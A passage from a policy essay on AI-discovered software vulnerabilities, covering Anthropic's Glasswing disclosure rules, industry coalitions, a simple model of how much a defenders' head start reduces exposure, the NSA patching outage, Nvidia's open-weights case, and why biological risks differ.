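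Anthropic's ledger partly answers Schneier's complaint about trust. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but once the report is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* also discloses that the company lowered its November totals after finding many duplicates among its own reports. But the ledger can't show whether Anthropic has listed everything it found.

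Glasswing's members had some influence on its rules. They had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements themselves, according to Tech Brew. In May Anthropic let them share findings with outsiders, including regulators, maintainers and the public (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes similar pressure from Congress. The rule improved, but Anthropic made the decision, and the outsiders with the most influence were already powerful.

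From January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, unless a patch comes sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws, but the maintainer with a 14-week queue would miss those deadlines. Anthropic therefore promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

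That promise covers only one sender. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, in which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others share a response team and a single disclosure process. The team can combine four reports of the same flaw into one. It will also maintain critical programs that have no maintainer, which led to a rumour that it would overrule maintainers who were too slow. In *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Wheeler (2026) replied that, according to the announcement, fixes go back to each project on its maintainers' terms.

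Less than two weeks before Akrites was announced, the security firm Chainguard announced Athena, a coalition with a similar purpose (SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites*). Polycentric governance allows for such overlap, and one body can continue if the other fails, but maintainers gain little if each body sends its own reports. The state also has a role, as EU law has since September required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours if attackers are actively using it, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

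### What a head start is worth

Suppose defenders get a model *h* months before somebody publishes an equivalent one, and each month they repair a share *r* of the systems still exposed. The share exposed on the day of publication is

(1 − r)ʰ.

If a share *u* of systems can never be repaired, it becomes

u + (1 − u)(1 − r)ʰ.

The table uses invented repair rates.

| Head start | 20% repaired each month | 40% repaired each month | 20% each month, but one system in ten is beyond repair |
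|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 41% | 13% | 47% |
| 6 months | 26% | 5% | 34% |
| 12 months | 7% | 0.2% | 16% |

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came close on one test just over four months after Glasswing began, so the first row may be the most realistic.

Speeding up repairs helps slightly more than lengthening the head start by the same proportion. If defenders repair 20% of the remaining exposed systems each month, doubling the head start from four months to eight would leave 17% of systems exposed, while doubling the repair rate to 40% would leave 13% exposed after four months. Defenders can also speed up their repairs without persuading a rival to delay a release.

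Averages understate the risk, because attackers choose their targets. If 7% of systems are exposed and the flaws are spread at random, a company with 50 systems has a 97% chance that at least one is exposed. Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as two-factor authentication and detailed activity logs.

Defenders continue to repair flaws after a model is published, and they can use the model to help. A copy of the model lasts forever, but a given flaw is useful to an attacker only until the last worthwhile target has installed the patch. The next model will find flaws that this one missed, so defenders need a new head start each time.

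### Where repair falls short

The first limit is money and staff. Anthropic's $4 million in donations would come to less than $6,000 per project if split evenly among the 680 that had received its reports. AI can draft patches, but someone who understands the program still has to check them. Akrites' members have promised engineers as well as funding, which addresses the shortage more directly than better flaw-finding does.

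A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Some factory controllers and medical devices can't be updated, or their makers no longer exist. US federal agencies now have three days to patch some flaws, or longer if they disconnect the system until they can update it (Risky Bulletin's *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules*). That rule makes sense for an office server, but a hospital may have no substitute for a scanner it disconnects.

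Patching in a hurry can cause failures. On 17 November the classified internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) began to fail, and by evening the agency had closed its headquarters to most employees. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed repairs to PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and said some systems had not come back up after patching (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). Several other sources gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). Four weeks earlier, the NSA had urged organizations to install critical PHP patches.

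People often attribute the outage to hurried patching, but officials have not explained how much testing the agency did first. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was also unknown whether AI had found the flaw. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). The failed repair disrupted the agency for a few days, and members of a commons can learn from mistakes of this kind.

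Glasswing's membership is a more serious weakness. Selecting members by how many people an attack would affect favours large organizations, so a small supplier to a hospital in a poor country may have to wait. Members can also lose access, as partners using the later Mythos 5 did for two weeks after the American export order. Not every user is purely a defender. The CyberWire relays a report that the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks, was using Mythos Preview. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will probably need such tools, but those outside the project have no vote on who gets access next.

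### Nvidia's case for open defence

Nvidia proposes that defenders should not have to be selected to get capable models. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies, which want governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). Nvidia argues that governments should combine openness with safeguards, testing and fast repairs instead of denying capable models to defenders (Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026)). NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists the company's contributions, including models, data and a free tool that makes AI agents easier to test and trace.

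A defender with its own copy of a model doesn't need anyone's approval, can't lose access and can examine private code without sending it to another company. Safeguards on a hosted model can block legitimate security work, and Anthropic lifts some of them only for professionals it has verified. Tse and colleagues count this independence among the benefits of open weights.

The disadvantage is that attackers get the weights on the same day, so *h* in the formula is zero and every system is still exposed. More people searching for flaws also means more reports for the same maintainers, unless the searchers write and test patches too. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because they run on its processors, just as Anthropic has one in hosted access.

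The two camps overlap more than their statements suggest. Nvidia and the Linux Foundation were both launch partners in Glasswing, and the Linux Foundation also joined the alliance (Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026)). A developer could use both approaches in turn, first giving a wide group of defenders hosted access, then releasing the weights once most of the serious flaws have been repaired. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was a short version of this, lasting about as long as maintainers need to patch one serious flaw.

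### Why biology is different

Shared defence works for software because a patch costs almost nothing to copy and most machines can install it within minutes. Nobody can update the human immune system like that. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first vaccines that had passed large trials reached the public that December. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to give them one at a time. If a society could protect only 2% of its still-exposed people each month, a twelve-month head start would leave 78% exposed.

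Coordinated disclosure also works poorly for biology. A security firm can confirm a software flaw by attacking an isolated computer, but nobody can test a new pandemic on people. Publishing a software flaw after the patch pushes users to update, whereas publishing a way to make a virus more dangerous could help attackers for decades, because there may be no equivalent of a patch. Nobody can reverse the deaths from an epidemic the way the NSA could restart its network.

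Safeguards on published models offer little extra protection. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's biological safeguards comparatively weak, and people who host the model themselves can get around them.

Some defences work even when nobody knows which disease is coming. Governments can store protective masks, improve the air in public buildings and test sewage for early signs of an outbreak, and companies that make DNA to order can check their customers. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, but they take years to put in place and would more often reduce an outbreak than prevent it. For biological risks, therefore, resilience is a much weaker substitute for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model or withholding its weights.
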